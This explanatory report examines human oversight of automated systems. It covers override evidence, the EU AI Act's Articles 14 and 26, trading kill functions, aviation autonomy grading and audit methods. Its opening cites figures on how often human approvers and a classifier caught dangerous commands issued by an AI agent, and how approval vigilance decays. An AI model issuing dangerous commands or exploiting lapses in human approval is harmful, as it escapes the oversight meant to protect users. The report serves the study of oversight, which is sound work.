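The software vendor Hyrax reports that Anthropic tested how often human testers and a classifier stopped dangerous commands. Of 1,053 such commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

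These results are a strong argument against relying on people to approve every command, but a weaker one for the classifier, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. If 10 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier that caught nine of them but wrongly blocked 2% of the safe ones would cause about 20 false alarms.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a much higher rate than for its individual commands. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve the other requests by reflex. This is plausible because a plan is a single larger decision made before work begins. But a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste, so users may reject many plans with no errors.

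Supervision also changes with experience. Blockchain News reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to approve less in advance and intervene more while the agent works. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, that part of this shift may only reflect users learning to change the settings, since the agent required manual approval by default at the time.

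A higher interruption rate could mean that experienced users notice more errors, give the agent harder tasks or interrupt unnecessarily. We would need to know what happened after each interruption to tell these explanations apart. All of these figures also come from Anthropic, which used its August results to justify a change to its own product. They should carry less weight than the studies of merchants and judges until an independent group repeats the tests.

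### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Experimental evidence directly supports showing people fewer but better-chosen alerts. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online participants to make 50 predictions each of the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. In one group, a program showed the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that doing so would improve the participant's own prediction. It showed the estimate in 37% of cases. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

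| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Advice accepted | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% | 51% | 23% |

Participants accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only occasionally, even if the timing was random. But randomly timed advice led to a lower score than constant advice, so choosing the right moments mattered too.

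Participants with selective advice scored higher and raised far fewer false alarms than those with constant advice, but they missed 51% of the violations instead of 42%. An engineer who mainly fears a delayed alarm might prefer constant advice despite its lower score. Engineers tuning an alert system should therefore weight the two kinds of error with their own values of $B$ and $C$.

Changing recommendations that people are likely to reject has also worked in practice. In warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm recommended a box size for each order but did not account for workers' ability to fold or compress some items. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that this cut overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Frequent overrides of the same kind can reveal a fault in the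 algorithm that its developers can fix.

Limiting the size of adjustments has a good theoretical basis. Suppose the loss from a wrong split grows with the square of its distance from the right one. Moving halfway to the right split then removes three quarters of the loss. Moving a right split half as far in the wrong direction causes only a quarter of the loss that the full move would have caused. If the software carries out a fraction $x$ of each change the engineer wants, and all her changes are the same size, her 40 good and 95 bad overrides have a total value of

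$$40\,\bigl(1-(1-x)^2\bigr) - 95\,x^2$$

Carrying out her overrides in full gives −55, and carrying them out halfway gives +6.25. The best fraction is about 30%, which is also the share of her overrides that are right, and it gives +11.9. An engineer whose overrides do harm on average can therefore still improve the network by making smaller changes. Smaller changes don't help when a partial correction is useless. If the hospital's alarm test needs 15 blocks, 10 may be no better than eight, so she also needs a way to override in full.

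People may also be more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which giving people some control over the output reduced their aversion to algorithms. Greater acceptance helps most where operators would otherwise switch off a good controller, but it doesn't show that their adjustments improve the results.

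People can also set bounds for the algorithm. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a petrol station manager who caps the price that a program may charge. The station around the corner charges \$4.80, so the manager sets a cap of \$5.00. If the program proposes \$5.10, the price becomes \$5.00. They show that such a cap usually adds nothing when the algorithm has plenty of data and keeps improving with it. The cap can help when the algorithm uses the wrong model, has learned from corrupted data or lacks relevant knowledge, such as a competitor's prices. The engineer's minimum of twelve urgent blocks is also such a bound, and it is most likely to help when she can name one of these faults.

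Putting more pressure on decision-makers does not seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame. An engineer may likewise accept a proposal she doubts if her employer would blame her for a failed override but not for a failed approval.

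There is only indirect evidence that training people or asking them for reasons improves their overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's financial resources, but they did not test this. Asking the engineer for a reason would take a few seconds per override and could help her notice when she is only guessing differently from the same measurements. People can always invent a reason, though, so the software should compare the reasons with the outcomes. If overrides explained by "hospital alarm test" usually turn out well and those explained by "queue looks long" usually don't, she knows which of her judgements to trust.

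## What laws and standards require of override

In most settings, a company can decide how far its staff may override a learned controller. The EU's AI Act limits this freedom for systems it classes as "high-risk", which must allow human oversight. Financial trading and aviation have separate rules that specify more exactly who may stop what.

Whether the Act covers the engineer's controller depends on what could happen if the controller fails. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk if their failure could endanger people's lives or health. A program that only allocates video capacity would probably not qualify, but one that decides how many blocks ambulance requests get might well qualify. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help companies decide such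 cases, although the draft notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company can't necessarily avoid the category by adding a person who clicks "approve". According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the draft looks at how much a system influences employment decisions, even when a human formally makes them.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In the running example, the provider is the controller's vendor and the deployer is the network company. Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes from the original version.

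The first paragraph requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The third lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The fourth lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

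| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | She knows that the controller has never trained on match traffic |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She knows that she is likely to approve proposals too readily |
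| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can tell that the good record for eight urgent blocks comes from ordinary evenings |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can replace 38, 4 and 8 with 30, 5 and 15 |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can hand the network to the old fixed split |

Clause (b) requires only awareness. An engineer could complete a course on automation bias, describe it correctly and still approve bad proposals.

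Clause (d) fits a recommendation that somebody reads before acting on it, such as a risk score for a defendant, but it fits fast controllers less well. The engineer can replace the next split but can't reverse the last one, because the half-second it governed is over. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" presumably let the vendor give her standing rules instead, but the article doesn't specify when a rule may replace a person's decision.

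The safe state in clause (e) takes more work than the stop button, because the vendor needs to supply a backup or tell the network company to provide one.

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate.

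### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The vendor can supply a stop button, but only the network company, as the deployer, can authorise the engineer to press it. A night-shift engineer who is competent to stop the controller but needs her manager's consent to do so arguably lacks the necessary authority.

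Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell affected workers before using it at a workplace. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, they must override the system by suspending its use, whatever the engineer on duty prefers, and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

They must keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A controller that decides twice a second makes over 31 million decisions in that time, so the company needs to be able to search the logs as well as store them. The duty covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. If the interceptor that holds the engineer's overrides is a separate product, its records may fall outside the duty, even though they would be the most useful.

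### Later dates and an unfinished standard

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still gives these dates.

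Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. It adds that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the Act treats systems meant for public authorities more strictly. A private network company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 applying.

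A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's official journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act followed in October 2026, but it covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, and gives no presumption of compliance with the oversight requirements.

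The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN lists a public enquiry that ran from August to 7 October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses in the draft on the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible, overload, and testing for automation bias. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state. Article 14 leaves these matters vague for a controller that decides twice a second, so the final wording will largely determine what vendors build.

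In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The European Commission has yet to issue its planned guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. Until it does, companies can consult the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

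Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 creates criminal penalties for failing to adopt required oversight of high-risk systems when the failure endangers life or safety. California has enacted a law requiring human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

### Kill functions in financial trading

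Trading firms have a much more precise duty than Article 14 imposes. Under Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able, as an emergency measure, to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it connects to. The regulation calls this *kill functionality*. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

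A supervisor can test this duty by choosing a venue and timing the cancellation. Article 14 has no comparable rule on what its stop button must reach or how fast it must act. The trading regulation also requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and it assigns monitoring to both the trader in charge and an independent risk function.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to a market to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not mention a kill switch.

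Article 15 of the EU regulation requires similar limits. The regulation allows a firm to send an order that the limits have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new order-routing code on one of Knight's eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once activated an old function, which was still on that server. The old function no longer worked with the part of the program that counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders.

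While handling 212 customer orders, the router produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about \$3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and \$3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, technicians tried to diagnose the problem on the live system. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

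Knight had set a \$2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but had not connected it to any automatic control. A connected limit could have stopped the program while the technicians looked for the cause. The technicians also needed a way to stop all order flow before they understood the fault. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough, because the router would have sent new ones and the completed trades would have remained.

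In Citigroup's case in London, the roles of person and program were reversed. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell \$58 million of shares entered 58 million in the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth \$444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 notice, hard limits blocked \$255 billion of it. The other \$189 billion went to an algorithm to be sold over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold \$1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order.

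A pop-up showed a trader at Citigroup's London trading company 711 warnings, and the system let him dismiss the soft ones without scrolling through the list, which he did. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the firm for having no hard limit that would have rejected the entire basket of orders, and found that its monitoring was too slow to escalate alerts. The Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

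People at Knight needed more power over the program, whereas Citigroup needed its program to hold the trader's order until someone independent had reviewed it. Both cases are consistent with a rule that lets one person stop or reduce activity immediately but requires a second person's approval to exceed a safety limit. Under that rule, the engineer could raise the urgent slice's minimum alone but would need a colleague's agreement to remove it.

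This arrangement works only if stopping is safer than continuing. That is usually true of a trading program, but the driverless taxis that stalled in San Francisco obstructed other traffic. For the network, a good rule would let the engineer switch to a tested backup on her own but require a second person for switching off both controllers.

### Grading authority in aviation

In its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first grades AI systems by how much authority the person still has, as follows.

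| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

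EASA's detailed guidance in that paper covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which build on this work. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft systems certified under EU aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules.

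The grading makes it harder to overstate human control. If the engineer sees proposals for new slices and approves them, that part of the controller resembles level 1B. The controller also divides blocks twice a second, and that part probably belongs at 3A, since she can do little until an alert reaches her. A vendor that graded this part honestly would have to show that the controller, its shield and its backup are safe during the time she needs to respond. Under Article 14, the vendor could list a stop button and a dashboard without stating how much authority they give her.

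### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He finds that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also finds that, by assuming people can, the policies give governments a false sense of security about using flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error instead of on the agency that chose the algorithm.

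The experiments on judges, radiologists and reviewers of software agents considerably support the first claim, although some groups of people did improve on an algorithm. The second claim is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without an oversight requirement. Green proposes an institutional remedy in which an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public must be able to review and approve this before the algorithm is used.

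*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer by listing what an overseer needs: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Time affects the first three, because a stop that comes too late changes nothing and a hurried person can neither gather information nor think carefully. On this account, oversight fails when particular conditions are missing, and an employer can supply at least some of them.

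The Act does better on some of these conditions than on others.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop; authority from the deployer | How quickly an override must take effect |
| Knowledge | Understanding of the system; correct interpretation; training | Information from outside the system, such as a message delay behind the stand |
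| Time | "Necessary support" | Minimum time per decision and maximum workload |
| Self-control and motives | Awareness of automation bias | Fatigue, targets and blame for a mistaken stop |

The gaps are mostly in working conditions, which the deployer controls. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can warn the engineer about over-reliance, but it can't stop her employer from giving her 720 approvals an hour. Criminal penalties like Italy's may deter people from omitting oversight altogether, but the example of the judges facing re-election suggests that they don't necessarily improve judgement.

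Article 14 offers some protection against Green's second problem. It requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use a reviewer to excuse a system that fails the requirements on accuracy or robustness. But the article doesn't explicitly require a trial showing that real overseers catch errors, and most providers of high-risk systems outside biometrics may assess their own compliance. Green's demand for evidence before deployment remains largely unmet unless the final standard or an auditor requires it.

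### What an auditor could ask for

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system's limits well enough. An auditor can still test several parts of oversight.

Causal power is the easiest to check. In an unannounced drill on a test network, the auditor could trigger a fault and measure how long the network takes to reach a safe state. If the urgent queue would pass its limit before the engineer could respond, she can't be the safeguard against that fault. The auditor should also ask who can change the limits, dismiss warnings or edit the routing that sends proposals to the interceptor, and check the log for changes that one person made alone.

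To assess knowledge, the auditor needs to reconstruct past decisions. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a discussion platform the Commission hosts, distinguishes a record that oversight occurred from evidence of what it looked like at a particular moment. In its example, a doctor overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital should be able to show what she saw, which version of the model made the recommendation and how confident the model was. The engineer's record should also include how long the proposal was on her screen and whether she could still have blocked it.

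Planting errors in a simulator, early and late in a shift, can show whether an engineer catches bad proposals, but a small test is weak evidence. An engineer who catches all 30 planted errors could still miss almost 10% in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to catch about 300 without a miss.

Staffing records, performance targets and the treatment of people who stopped the controller unnecessarily are evidence of motives. If the last engineer to stop it unnecessarily was reprimanded, her colleagues have a reason to wait before stopping it next time.

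Finally, the auditor should ask the company to show what would happen if the engineer caught no errors all evening. If ambulance requests would then wait too long, the company's safety case depends on the share of errors she catches, and the company has to use the results of the drills and planted errors to show that this share is high enough. If it can't, it should add a hard limit or use a simpler controller before the next match.
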